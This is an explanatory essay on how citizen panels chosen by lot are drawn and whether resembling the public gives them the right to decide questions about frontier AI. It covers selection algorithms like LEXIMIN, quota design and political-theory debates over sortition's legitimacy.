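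*Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* (Germann, 2025) used this method with 1,308 adults in Ireland, a country that has held several prominent citizens' assemblies. Respondents first said whether they supported a basic income of €200 a week. They then read one of six accounts of how parliament decided the question. In one account parliament acted alone, in another it first consulted a citizen panel that closely matched the population, and in the other four the panel had too many graduates or too many people who disagreed with the respondent. In every account, parliament decided against what the respondent wanted.

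That ending made everyone a decision loser, meaning someone who wanted a different outcome. Winners tend to accept a decision however it came about, so researchers learn little about the procedure from their answers. Losers also matter more in practice. Democratic states try to keep coercion to a minimum, as Esaiasson has pointed out, so they need disappointed citizens to accept decisions voluntarily. But an experiment with only losers can't show how much procedure matters compared with winning.

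Germann asked respondents "How fair do you think matters were when the decision was taken?" and how willing they were to accept the decision, with answers from 0 to 10. These questions are typical of the field. Researchers often express the resulting differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers are spread. If the standard deviation is 2.5 points, a half-point gap between two groups is 0.2 standard deviations, which most researchers would call small.

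Germann also checked whether people had paid attention. About 93 percent correctly remembered whether a panel had been involved, but only 67 percent remembered the exact version they had read. Such inattention usually makes an effect look smaller than it is among careful readers.

A conjoint experiment can vary many details at once, whereas a vignette experiment can vary only a few before the groups become too small to compare. Respondents typically see two imaginary bodies side by side, choose one, and repeat the task several times with new pairs. A computer picks each body's features at random. With four selection methods, three levels of expertise, two sets of powers and three sources of funding, there are 72 possible bodies (4 × 3 × 2 × 3). If respondents choose independently funded bodies 60 percent of the time and company-funded ones 40 percent of the time, independent funding raises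 a body's chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points compared with company funding, averaged over the other features. Researchers can compare that figure with the effect of, say, having equal numbers of men and women.

In these averages, a feature can have a positive effect even though most people mildly dislike it, if a minority cares enough about it to base every choice on it. Respondents also have to choose between two bodies, so they may pick one even if they think neither has any right to regulate AI.

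### From survey answers to a real dispute

Random assignment gives good evidence that a description caused a difference in people's answers. It is less certain whether the same people would behave differently in a real dispute, because people give up nothing by saying "I would accept this". The Swedish classroom experiments are reassuring because they involved real money and gave much the same results as the imaginary decisions. But they also relied on what pupils said about their willingness to comply, and giving up a class party is a small loss compared with losing a job.

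Vignettes also give people information they might never otherwise see. Germann told respondents exactly how far a panel departed from the population, but noted that the Irish media had hardly discussed the real biases of Ireland's assemblies. He also reminded respondents beforehand that the decision could be made in different ways, a standard step that draws attention to procedure. In ordinary life, most people would hear about the decision first and might never learn who sat on the panel. The experiments therefore measure the effect that composition can have once people know about it.

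A bitter dispute could make a panel's composition better known but also make it look less favourable. If a panel blocked a popular AI model, the losing side would have a reason to search for any group the panel under-represented and to publicise embarrassing remarks by its members. Respondents in a typical vignette experiment hear from no such opponents and answer within minutes of reading.

These surveys measure whether the public accepts a decision, but developers' acceptance also counts. Members of the public who reject a ruling on frontier AI can protest, vote differently or stop using a product, while a developer can sue, lobby the government or move the work to another country. Even if a survey found that 80 percent of people would accept a panel's decision to stop a release, the developer might still take the panel to court.

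## How a mirrored panel is drawn, and how close the match can be

A developer that wants to discredit a citizen panel's ruling can challenge how organisers chose the members. Organisers usually invite randomly chosen people, collect the volunteers, set quotas, draw the panel from the volunteers by lottery, and replace members who drop out. Any of these steps can make the panel differ from the population, and organisers can correct only some of the differences.

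### Invitations and volunteers

If organisers have a national list of residents, they can draw names from it. In Germany, municipalities hold the lists, so organisers have to pick municipalities before they pick people. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) presents algorithms for this step and tests them on data from the German Citizens' Assembly on Nutrition. Organisers want to contact few municipalities but still spread the invitation letters fairly. One condition in the paper is that, among the municipalities contacted, a larger one should get at least as many letters as a smaller one.

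Most people decline the invitation or ignore it. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) puts typical response rates between 2 and 5 percent. According to figures Germann collected, 3 percent of those invited to Belgium's G1000 agreed to take part, 7 percent for British Columbia's Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform and 8 percent for the Dutch Civic Forum. Of those then selected, 70 percent turned up to the first meeting in Belgium, 63 percent in British Columbia and 52 percent in the Netherlands.

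Low take-up does harm mainly because the people who accept an invitation differ from the people who refuse, a problem called self-selection bias. Suppose that 30 percent of adults have a degree, and that 6 percent of graduates accept an invitation but only 2 percent of other people do. If the organisers send 10,000 letters, they get 180 graduates and 140 non-graduates, so graduates make up 56 percent of the volunteers. Sending 100,000 letters would produce ten times as many volunteers, but 56 percent of them would still be graduates.

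Citizen panels most often over-represent graduates, older people and men, according to the studies Germann cites. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, whose work led to the legalisation of abortion, had too many graduates and too many middle- and upper-class members.

### What chance does to a small panel

Even if everyone accepted the invitation, a purely random panel would differ from the population by luck. By the same arithmetic as for the call-centre workers, a panel of *n* members has a 0.95^*n* chance of leaving out a group that makes up 5 percent of the population. The table gives this chance for three panel sizes, and the chance that a group with 45 percent of the population gets a share of seats at least five percentage points too high or too low.

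| Panel size | Chance that a 5% group has no member | Chance that a 45% group's share is off by five points or more |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 54% | 78% |
| 40 | 13% | 63% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

A panel of 40 should have 18 members from the 45 percent group. It will have 17, 18 or 19 in only about 37 percent of draws, and any other number misses the group's share by at least five percentage points. The typical error shrinks slowly as members are added, in inverse proportion to the square root of the panel's size. Keeping this group's share within five points in 19 draws out of 20 would take about 380 members, but Germann notes that most panels have between about a dozen and 250.

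An unadjusted lottery gives people equal chances of selection but is poor at matching a panel to the population, at least when the panel is small enough to hold a conversation. Organisers use quotas to correct for both chance imbalances in the draw and bias in who volunteers.

### Setting the quotas

A quota sets the minimum and maximum number of panel members from a group. For instance, organisers might require that a panel of 40 include between 19 and 21 women. They usually set quotas for sex, age and education, and often for ethnicity, region or political opinion. To fill these quotas, they need population figures from a census or survey and a form on which volunteers report their own characteristics.

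Quotas fix the totals for each group but not for combinations of groups. If a panel of 40 must have 20 women and ten people under 30, it can meet both quotas with ten young women or with none. The example of young women comes from an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020).

Organisers could also set a quota for young women, but they would run out of seats if they did this for every combination of characteristics. Two sexes, four age groups and twelve regions make 96 combinations, more than twice the seats on a panel of 40. Six characteristics with three possible values each make 729 combinations (3^6). As Ebadian and Micha explain in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024), the number of quotas needed to cover every combination grows exponentially with the number of characteristics, so organisers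 cannot satisfy them all. Organisers can compromise by setting joint quotas for, say, gender and race, and a separate quota for income.

Even separate quotas can conflict if the volunteers are too few or too alike. Suppose all the volunteers from one region are over 60. Every seat the organisers give that region then also uses up a seat for older people. Flanigan and colleagues analysed data from ten real panels. For one of them, no combination of volunteers could meet the exact targets, and the organisers had ranked the targets so they knew which to give up.

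### What quotas cost the volunteers

Suppose half of a town's adults are graduates, and a panel of four must have two graduates and two non-graduates. Eight graduates and two non-graduates volunteer. Each graduate has a 0.25 chance of a seat (2 ÷ 8), while both non-graduates are certain to get one (2 ÷ 2). Without the quota, each of the ten would have a 0.4 chance (4 ÷ 10).

If the organisers sent equal numbers of letters to graduates and non-graduates, a non-graduate was only a quarter as likely to volunteer. The quota offset this by giving non-graduates who volunteered a better chance of selection, so before anyone replied, the average person in each group had the same chance of joining the panel. A graduate who wants to serve may still find the quota unfair and feel that she lost a seat because so many other graduates volunteered.

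Quotas also reward dishonesty. If one of the eight graduates claims to have no degree, there are three apparent non-graduates for two seats, and her chance of being chosen rises from 0.25 to 0.67. The two real non-graduates are no longer certain to be chosen, and the panel may end up with three graduates while its published profile shows two.

### The LEXIMIN algorithm

Quotas make some inequality in volunteers' chances of selection unavoidable, but the software that organisers used until about 2020 produced far more than necessary. It filled the panel one person at a time, choosing at random among the volunteers who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. This usually produced a panel that met the quotas, but it did not control each volunteer's chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues found that some people had almost no chance, especially those whose characteristics were all over-represented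 among the volunteers.

They wrote a replacement called LEXIMIN. Among all lotteries over whole panels that meet the quotas, it picks one that gives the volunteer least likely to be chosen the highest possible chance. It breaks ties by maximizing the second-lowest chance, then the third-lowest, and so on.

A small example shows the steps. A panel of two must have one woman and one man, and also one graduate and one non-graduate. Six people volunteer:

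- Ann and Beth are women with degrees.
- Carl and Dan are men without degrees.
- Eve is a woman without a degree.
- Frank is a man with a degree.

Ann and Beth can each serve with Carl or Dan, and Eve can serve only with Frank. This makes five valid panels, but LEXIMIN doesn't need to list them all. It might start with two, Ann with Carl and Eve with Frank. The best lottery over these two gives each panel a one-half chance, but Beth and Dan have no chance because they are on neither panel. The algorithm then searches for the valid panel that would most improve the lottery, and finds Beth with Dan. With three panels at one third each, all six people have a one-third chance. Two seats shared among six people can't give everyone more than one third, so no other panel can improve the lottery and the search ends. LEXIMIN then draws one of the three panels at random.

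The rule about the second-lowest chance matters when the quotas limit one group more than another. Suppose four graduates compete for one seat and two non-graduates compete for another. No lottery can give all four graduates more than a 0.25 chance. A lottery could give each graduate that chance and still give one non-graduate a 0.25 chance and the other 0.75. LEXIMIN would raise the lower non-graduate chance until both were 0.5.

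A real pool has too many valid panels for any computer to list. But a fairest lottery needs only a small number of them, so the software can add promising panels until no other panel would improve the result. This took between a few seconds and 67 minutes on an ordinary laptop for the ten real panels that six organisations in Europe and North America had recruited.

For one panel of 30, drawn from 321 volunteers, the average chance of being selected was 9.3 percent. The older software gave the least likely volunteer a chance of at most 0.03 percent, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 4.7 percent. Across the ten panels, the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was 26 to 65 percent of the average, and 13 to 56 percent of volunteers had a lower chance under the older software than anyone had under LEXIMIN. The improvement was small for only one panel, whose loose quotas had given the older software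 plenty of freedom in choosing members.

People with over-represented characteristics volunteer more often, but Flanigan and colleagues showed that this can't fully make up for their low chances in the older software's draw. In the typical case, the average volunteer's chance was more than 100 times that of the least likely one. If 2 percent of people accept an invitation on average, the least likely volunteer would have to accept more than 200 percent of the time to make up the difference, which is impossible.

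LEXIMIN also allows the draw to be held in public. For an assembly in Michigan, the researchers turned LEXIMIN's lottery into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999. Lottery machines drew the three digits, and each volunteer could look up how many panels included them. This is an advantage for a body that oversees powerful companies, because outsiders can check the final draw without trusting whoever ran it. They would still have to trust the organisers about who got letters and what the quotas were.

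LEXIMIN raises low chances of selection without regard to high ones, so someone who falsely claims a rare combination of characteristics can greatly increase their own. Baharav and Flanigan analysed this weakness in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024). The opposite rule, which keeps the highest chance as low as possible, often leaves many volunteers with no chance. Organisers therefore have to balance protection against lying with fairness to honest volunteers.

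### Making the draw more random

In LEXIMIN's lottery for the six volunteers, Ann never serves with Dan, although the quotas allow it, and whenever she is selected, so is Carl. De Azevedo and Gölz object to such links between volunteers in *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026). The fairest lotteries can create these links because they choose among only a few panels. Many different lotteries can also give people the same individual chances, and arbitrary details of the software determine which one the organisers use.

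Their alternative is to draw the right number of volunteers at random and start again if they don't meet the quotas, which makes every valid panel equally likely. Redrawing would take far too long with real quotas, so their algorithm gets the same result by counting valid panels in an efficient order. It worked for 78 of 86 real selection problems and failed only where there were unusually many quotas.

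Volunteers can still have different chances of selection when every valid panel is equally likely. In the example, Ann appears on two of the five valid panels and Eve on only one, so Ann's chance is twice Eve's. De Azevedo and Gölz therefore offer another version, in which organisers specify each volunteer's chance and the algorithm finds the most random lottery that matches those chances. The table compares the three lotteries.

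| | LEXIMIN, with three panels | All valid panels equally likely | Most random lottery with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Carl | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Ann and Dan | 0 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Beth and Carl | 0 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Beth and Dan | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Eve and Frank | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| **Ann's chance of a seat** | 1/3 | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| **Eve's chance of a seat** | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/3 |

More randomness makes the panel harder to predict, so members are harder to bribe or lobby in advance. It also helps somewhat with characteristics the organisers forgot to set quotas for. When de Azevedo and Gölz removed one category of quotas, such as age, panels drawn with their method were more likely than LEXIMIN-type panels to meet the removed quotas by chance. Their panels also tended to include a wider range of combinations of characteristics.

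### Replacing people who drop out

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members withdraw or don't turn up. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined dropout in 25 assemblies, 22 in Canada and three in the United States. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out more often. The researchers suspect that people with little money find it harder to overcome illness, failed childcare and last-minute shifts. Many of those who drop out belong to groups that also volunteer less, so dropout can undo part of what the quotas achieved.

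Organisers have to choose alternates to fill empty seats before they know who will drop out. Some select a duplicate panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Others add extra members from groups where they expect dropouts.

Assos and colleagues use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's probability of dropping out. Their software then simulates 300 possible sets of dropouts and picks the alternates who would, on average, bring the panel closest to its quotas. In a test where the software was given the true probabilities, a pool of alternates half the size of the panel worked as well as having every remaining volunteer available as an alternate.

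The results were less clear when the researchers replayed the actual dropouts from the three American assemblies. A version that treated everyone as equally likely to drop out did best in two of them, though only one person dropped out in one of those. The estimated dropout probabilities were poor in both, and the data lacked some likely causes, such as how far members lived from the meeting. Choosing a good combination of alternates seems to help even when the estimates are poor, but predicting who will leave helps only if organisers keep better records.

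The software picks the alternates who fit best, so these places are not filled by lottery. A volunteer who worked out what kind of alternate the organisers needed might falsely claim to be one. Assos and colleagues suggest drawing lots among equally good sets of alternates, but if there is only one best set, organisers must accept either a worse match or a less random selection.

### Rotating panels

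A permanent body can represent small groups over time even if no single panel has room for them all. Since 2019, Belgium's German-speaking community has had a standing citizens' council and panels whose members change. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalaycı and Micha, 2026) gives the example of a population with one group that has half the people, one that has a quarter and two that have an eighth each. On a panel of four, the largest group gets two seats and the next largest gets one. The two smallest groups have to share the last seat, so one can have it on the first panel and the other on the second.

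A group is generally entitled to a member once its share of the population, multiplied by the number of seats filled so far, reaches one. If call-centre workers make up one percent of adults, they are due a seat by the time 100 have been filled, so a series of 40-person panels would have to include one by the third panel. But if the first panel decided whether a company could release the system that replaced them, they might not have had a member on it. Rotating panels therefore suit a body that makes many similar decisions better than one that makes a few large ones.

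Kalaycı and Micha's algorithms approximate this kind of fairness while giving everyone an equal chance of serving. Their guarantees weaken quickly as the number of panels grows if each panel must be representative both by itself and combined with the earlier ones. The guarantees stay much stronger if only the panels chosen so far, taken together, have to be representative. The algorithms also need a measure of how well any one person can represent any other, and somebody has to decide what should count toward it.

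### Which characteristics people care about

All these methods take the list of characteristics as given. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) asked the public what should be on the list. They ran two conjoint experiments in the UK, in which respondents saw pairs of imaginary panel members. From each pair, respondents picked the person who would better represent them, meaning someone with a similar background, experiences and concerns.

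Every profile gave the person's gender, age group, ethnicity, education, disability status, region and type of area. In the first survey, 1,151 respondents made five choices for an assembly on various issues, using profiles that also gave a political party. They then made five more for an assembly on climate change, using profiles that replaced party with level of concern about climate change. In the second survey, 576 other respondents made ten choices for a climate assembly, using profiles that gave both party and climate concern. Each characteristic had an even chance of matching the respondent's own, so the researchers could measure how much a mismatch reduced a person's chance of being chosen.

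Party mattered most for the general assembly. For the climate assembly, climate concern mattered most when party did not appear. When both appeared, party came first and climate concern second, ahead of every demographic characteristic. Age and region generally came next, while disability and type of area had small effects.

Demographics still affected respondents' choices. In the general assembly, being in a different age group from the respondent reduced a person's chance of being chosen by about 21 percentage points among respondents aged 16 to 29, and by 10 to 12 points among older respondents. Being of a different gender reduced it by about 12 points among women and 5 among men. The researchers treat these comparisons between groups as exploratory, because they did not formally test whether the groups differed.

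They also tried to predict the choices of respondents whose answers they had held back. For the second survey, a simple model that used only demographics was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding party raised this to 66 percent, adding climate concern raised it to 65 percent, and adding both raised it to 69 percent. Party and climate concern each improved the predictions even when the other was already in the model, so a person's views on climate can't be fully inferred from her party.

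Some respondents wanted qualities that would be hard to set quotas for. When the researchers asked the second group what else would help, the most common suggestions, from 27 people, concerned how people deliberate, such as listening, honesty and openness. Another 22 mentioned income, class or housing. One respondent in the first survey wrote that they "couldn't care less about my representative's background" as long as the representative agreed with them.

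The wording of the task limits what these results show. The researchers told respondents that people who don't take part can be represented by someone with a similar background, then asked them to choose on similarity. The experiments therefore show which similarities people value when they are looking for similarity, but not that they prefer a similar member to an expert or to someone who is fair. Respondents also judged individuals rather than whole panels. Someone might want a representative who shares her party and still think a panel made up entirely of that party was unfair.

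### Whether other quotas can stand in for an opinion

Kalayci and colleagues used simulated panels to test whether a panel with the right mix of ages, regions and parties also has the right mix of views. If it does, organisers may not need to ask about opinions. The researchers treated their 1,151 respondents as the population and drew 250 panels of 40 in each of four ways, using LEXIMIN wherever there were quotas. They then measured how much each panel's mix of climate concern differed from that of all the respondents.

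Error here is the share of seats that would have to go to people with a different level of concern for the panel to match society. An error of 0.10 on a panel of 40 means that four members would have to be replaced.

| How the panel was drawn | Mean error on climate concern | Seats out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with no quotas | 0.094 | 3.8 |
| Quotas for seven demographic characteristics | 0.095 | 3.8 |
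| Demographic quotas and party | 0.091 | 3.6 |
| Demographic quotas, party and climate concern | 0.035 | 1.4 |

Quotas on seven demographic traits did no better than a random draw, and adding a party quota barely helped. In repeat tests with panels of 20, 60 and 80 people and with tighter and looser quotas, demographic and party quotas sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, while direct quotas on climate concern beat a random draw every time.

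The party quota had so little effect even though party is related to climate concern. Of the 156 Green supporters, 107 were very concerned, compared with 26 of the 172 supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party. But of the 355 Labour supporters, 159 were very concerned and 158 were fairly concerned. A party quota gives Labour about 12 of the 40 seats, but chance determines how concerned the people in those seats are.

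The association between party and concern was 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V), so by a rough calculation party accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in concern (0.26²). Matching a panel on party removes only that part, so it should reduce the typical error by between 3 and 4 percent (1 − √0.93), which is close to what the simulation found. To halve the error, party would have to account for three quarters of the variation.

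The simulation leaves out self-selection, because the volunteers and the population were the same people. Demographic quotas could therefore help more in a real selection than they did here. If graduates volunteered more often than others and were also more worried about the climate, a quota for education would correct part of the resulting bias. But quotas could not correct the bias that would arise if worried people within each demographic group were more likely to volunteer.

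### Matching a panel on attitudes to AI

The same problem probably applies to AI, though this is an inference, since Kalayci and colleagues did not ask about AI. If worry about AI is as weakly correlated with age, education and party as worry about the climate is, a panel on frontier AI could match the public on all three and still misrepresent the public's views roughly as badly as a randomly drawn panel.

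Self-selection could make the mismatch worse. Suppose 40 percent of adults are very worried about AI, and 6 percent of them accept an invitation, compared with 3 percent of everyone else. If the organisers send 10,000 letters, they get 240 very worried volunteers and 180 others. A panel of 40 drawn from these volunteers would have about 23 very worried members, instead of the 16 needed to match the population. If worry is spread evenly across demographic groups, demographic quotas won't correct this. The panel could also tilt the other way if people who like AI are the keenest to talk about it.

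Organisers could correct for this by asking volunteers about AI on the form and setting quotas for their answers, much as they already do for political opinion. But a census can't supply the target for worry about AI as it can for age, so they would need a good survey of the public. The survey answers may depend heavily on the wording because the subject is so new. A company that expected the panel to regulate it would have a strong interest in which question the organisers chose.

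Opinions are also easier to fake than ages. With the volunteers above, a quota of 16 very worried members would give each very worried person a 6.7 percent chance of a seat and everyone else 13.3 percent. A campaigner who wanted to halt AI development could double her chance by claiming to be relaxed about it, and an advocacy group could advise all its supporters to do the same. Organisers could make this harder by asking several questions and not revealing which one the quota uses until after the draw. But then outsiders could not check the quotas in advance, which would make the lottery less open and so less convincing.

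## Whether resemblance gives a body the right to decide

Suppose organisers draw a panel of 40 that matches a country on age, sex, education and worry about AI. The panel hears evidence for four weekends, then votes 24 to 16 to stop a company from releasing a new model. Millions of people wanted to use the model, and any of them could ask why 24 strangers may decide this for them. The panel's defenders could answer that everybody had the same chance of a seat, that the panel decided as the public would have if it had heard the evidence, or that the groups with most to lose were on the panel. These answers rest on different premises, and some depend more than others on the panel's resemblance to the public.

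### Equal chances of a seat

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and the philosopher Alexander Guerrero both argue that ordinary people chosen by lot could do much of the work of elected politicians. Landemore's book *Open Democracy* (2020) proposes a new kind of popular rule centred on randomly selected assemblies. Guerrero's *Lottocracy* (2024) proposes a system without elections. Greene's review of the book, also titled *Lottocracy* (2026), describes Guerrero's plan for 20 legislatures, each with 450 people and responsible for a single issue such as health care or trade.

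One argument for such bodies starts from equality:

1. All members of the public have an equal claim to rule.
2. When there are too few seats for everyone with an equal claim, giving each person an equal chance of a seat respects those claims.
3. A lottery gives each person an equal chance, while elections and appointments do not.
4. So a body chosen by lot has a right to rule that elected and appointed bodies lack.

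Elections fail the third premise's test of equal chances because candidates have to stand out, which usually takes money, fame or connections. Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, repeat Guerrero's 2014 figures for the US Congress, where nearly half the members were worth over a million dollars and more than half were lawyers or bankers. Arash Abizadeh, a political theorist at McGill, adds that voters in a free election may reject a candidate for her race or sex. Appointment makes chances even less equal. Most Europeans have no chance of joining the EU's scientific panel, for example, because it requires a doctorate or its equivalent.

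The first premise is doubtful for jobs that need training. An abstract on the sortition blog Equality by Lot (2016) argues that election or appointment makes sense when an office is scarce and people's claims to it are unequal. Testing whether a model can find security holes fits that description, but deciding how much risk a country should accept in exchange for the model's benefits does not obviously fit it, because a doctorate in computer science gives no one a special claim to settle that question. The premise therefore applies to only part of an AI oversight body's work.

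If the third premise means that everyone who wants a seat has the same chance of getting one, it is false of real lotteries. Quotas give better odds to volunteers from groups that volunteer less often, and even the fairest selection software leaves some volunteers with about half the average chance or less. Defenders can reply that the equality that matters is in the invitations, because organisers can give everyone the same chance of receiving a letter. But a cleaner on night shifts who cannot get four weekends off has less chance of serving than a retired teacher who got the same letter. Organisers can narrow this gap by offering pay and childcare.

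Even if every chance were equal, the argument would support lotteries, not resemblance. A country could give everyone an equal chance by drawing one adult by lot each year and letting her alone decide everything about AI. That would satisfy the second and third premises, but one person cannot resemble a population. Equal chances and resemblance can also conflict, as with quotas. Someone who thinks a panel of 40 has a better right to decide than a single randomly chosen ruler must have another reason, perhaps that 40 people check one another or that they bring more of the public's concerns.

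### A chance of power and a share of it

The inference from the second and third premises to the conclusion has drawn the most criticism. In *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), the philosopher Cristina Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati argue that a lottery equalises only people's chance of exercising "unilateral power over others". As Pénigaud de Mourgues explains in *The Oasis and the Mirage*, a review of their book, they contrast this with voting, where voters choose between programmes and together limit what the winners can do until the next election. In a lottery, the few people selected have all the power for a while and everyone else has none.

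Guerrero replies that a single vote almost never changes an election. According to Greene, he puts a person's lifetime chance of serving in a lottocratic institution at roughly 12 percent, and considers this more meaningful than a tiny chance of deciding who wins. His 20 legislatures alone could not produce those odds in a large country, so the 12 percent presumably counts many other bodies. The legislatures would have 9,000 seats in total, and if a country with 270 million adults refilled them all every year, an adult would have about a 0.2 percent chance of serving in 60 years. A 100-seat global assembly on AI, also refilled every year, would give a person about one chance in 1.4 million over the same period.

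Greene thinks that comparing the odds misses some of what people value in voting. A protest vote lets someone register discontent and may also push a party to change its platform. Under Guerrero's system, a mass movement for reform would have no obvious outlet. People who wanted to slow AI development could campaign for sympathetic candidates in an election, but they could not win seats on a randomly selected panel by campaigning. They could only try to change public opinion and hope that this influenced the next panel's members.

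Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that people who lose a lottery are owed not only equal chances beforehand but also a result that could easily have gone the other way. The draw for seats usually meets this second condition, but the panel's vote often doesn't, and the better the panel mirrors society, the less easily the vote could have gone differently. If 30 percent of the public holds a view, and members vote as they would have before the panel met, a randomly drawn panel of 40 would have a majority for that view only about once in 400 draws. With a proportional quota for the view, it never would. A permanent minority therefore loses on a mirrored panel much as it does in a referendum, so equal chances of a seat are little consolation to it.

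Abizadeh (2020), in *Representation, Bicameralism, Political Equality, and Sortition*, accepts part of the criticism. He thinks lotteries serve equality and impartiality, but elections are how people exercise political agency and hold representatives accountable. He would therefore keep Canada's elected chamber and fill its Senate by lot. He thus concedes that an equal chance of selection is not enough to give a body the right to rule alone.

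### Whether a fair draw leads to fair influence

Landa and Pevnick doubt that even a perfectly fair lottery would give people equal influence over what the body decides. Wealthy groups would still have every reason to shape public opinion, which shapes the members' opinions. Energy companies, for example, would try to influence what people think about climate change whether members were elected or chosen by lottery.

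Guerrero expects less of this influence because randomly selected people won't have followed most issues closely and will learn about them from witnesses. Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, another discussion of his book, questions whether learning from witnesses can undo the effects of media controlled by powerful groups. Members who have read for years that regulation would give a rival country the lead in AI may judge what witnesses say against that claim.

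Members could also trade their influence for future jobs. Unlike a politician seeking re-election, a panel member does not have to avoid angering voters, because she will leave office however she behaves. If a company is known for giving good jobs to helpful former members, she has a reason to help it even without an explicit offer. Appointed bodies run a similar risk, as when one of Anthropic's trustees left to become an executive at the company. Such a move need not involve wrongdoing, but the prospect of one could affect how an overseer behaves.

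Some advocates of lotteries expect resemblance itself to prevent corruption, because a rule that most of a mirrored panel accepts is probably one that most of the public would accept. Landa and Pevnick concede some truth in this, but note that members differ from the public in an important way because they hold office. Even if a panel matched the population on every characteristic when it was drawn, its members could soon have interests of their own, since they can vote themselves generous pay or favour a company that might reward them later.

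Penalties for misconduct would help, and many historical systems that used lotteries had severe ones. But the threat of punishment would put people off serving. Landa and Pevnick suspect that those who still agreed would be less averse to risk, keener on fame or more confident in their own abilities than other people of the same age and education. Stronger accountability would then make the panel mirror society less closely. Making service compulsory would fix this, but they think it would restrict individual freedom too much.

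These arguments are predictions based on incentives. No country chooses its lawmakers by lottery, so nobody can observe whether such lawmakers would be easier to buy than elected ones. Existing panels have mostly behaved well, but Landa and Pevnick think this is partly because so little has depended on them. A binding vote on a frontier model could cost a company billions, which would give it far more reason to influence members than anyone has to influence a typical deliberative poll.

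Their comparison is also less relevant to AI than it might seem, because they compare lotteries with well-designed elections, and most existing AI oversight bodies are appointed. Voters can remove the government that runs the UK's AI Security Institute, but they cannot remove Anthropic's trustees or an auditor that a company picked for itself. In Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens’ Assembly*, Landemore and Rich Wilson describe a proposal for a global citizens' assembly to replace or supplement OpenAI's appointed board members. Their main reason is the conflict between a company's profits and humanity's welfare. On that argument, the assembly's advantage is its independence from the company, and a panel of well-paid judges might also be independent.

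### What the public would think

A second argument gives resemblance a much larger role. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which researchers survey a random sample of the public, let them hear evidence and discuss it in small groups, and then survey them again. Fishkin wants to find out what the public "would think" if it had a better opportunity to consider the matter, whereas an ordinary poll records what people think when they may know little about it. He asks for a sample that is "as representative as possible in both demographics and attitudes" (Revel and Pénigaud, *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, 2025).

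Others have turned this method of research into an argument for authority:

1. A panel matches the public before it starts work.
2. The panel then learns about the issue and deliberates under good conditions.
3. So its conclusion is the one the public would reach under the same conditions.
4. People should accept the conclusion that the public would reach if it were informed.
5. So the public should defer to the panel.

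Sutherland's *What Sortition Can and Cannot Do* places Fishkin among those who would limit randomly selected bodies to advising or educating. The Australian philosopher John Burnheim goes further. In a passage Landa and Pevnick quote, he proposes that a society adopt a convention of accepting the decisions of a group that is well informed, well motivated and statistically representative of that society's range of interests.

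The first premise is hard to meet. The simulations of climate assemblies showed that demographic quotas can leave a panel's opinions no closer to the public's than a plain lottery would. But suppose panels did match the public on average, and 55 percent of the public would support releasing a model after hearing the evidence. If each member's final view were an independent draw from that informed public, a panel of 40 would have a majority against release about 21 percent of the time and tie another 10 percent. Members also influence one another as they deliberate, so one persuasive speaker could move several votes and make the panel even less reliable.

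A panel's verdict is therefore an estimate of informed opinion. Organisers could improve it by running several panels on the same question with different moderators and witnesses. If all five panels opposed releasing a model, it would be hard to attribute the result to chance or one forceful member. If they split three to two, the case for deferring to any one of them would be weak. The estimate also depends on the options the panel is given. Revel and Pénigaud point out that participants in a deliberative poll don't set the options they choose from. A panel asked only whether to release a model might never say that it would prefer a six-month delay.

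### Lafont's objection

Lafont thinks the argument fails even if the panel is a perfect sample. Suppose 16 of the 40 members oppose a release at the start, the same proportion as in the country, and 28 oppose it after four weekends of evidence. The members now know more about AI than almost anyone who resembles them, and their opinions no longer match the public's. The deliberation that was supposed to improve their judgement has also removed whatever authority the panel got from mirroring public opinion. Lafont and Urbinati conclude that a panel cannot claim to be both a mirror of the public and a filter for its opinions.

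Defenders of panels can answer that the change is intended, because the panel is meant to resemble an informed public. No such public exists, they can say, so comparing the panel with the uninformed one proves nothing. Pénigaud de Mourgues adds that elections are also supposed to both reflect the variety of opinion and select the best of it, and nobody finds this contradictory. This is a good reply to the charge of incoherence, but the panel's authority still rests on a claim about what people would think if they were informed, and the people who must live with the decision may think the opposite.

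Lafont's other point is harder to answer. Consider a woman outside the panel who wants the model released and learns that 28 members ended up against release and 12 in favour. Even if the vote shows exactly how an informed public would divide, she can't tell from it which side she would have been on. She might have sided with the 12, who heard the same evidence and still favoured release. Asking her to treat the majority's conclusion as her own considered view is asking her to defer blindly. Lafont holds that people governed by a policy need some sense of whether it rests on reasons they can reasonably accept, which they can't get from a vote count.

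Representative democracy also involves deference. Few people read the laws their parliaments pass, and they accept jury verdicts from trials they never attended. Landa and Pevnick argue that voters still judge for themselves, since at the next election they evaluate what their representatives have done. They can do this without understanding the legislation, by looking at results such as jobs or prices. When a panel replaces elections, citizens may still criticise or protest, but the procedure does not depend on their opinion.

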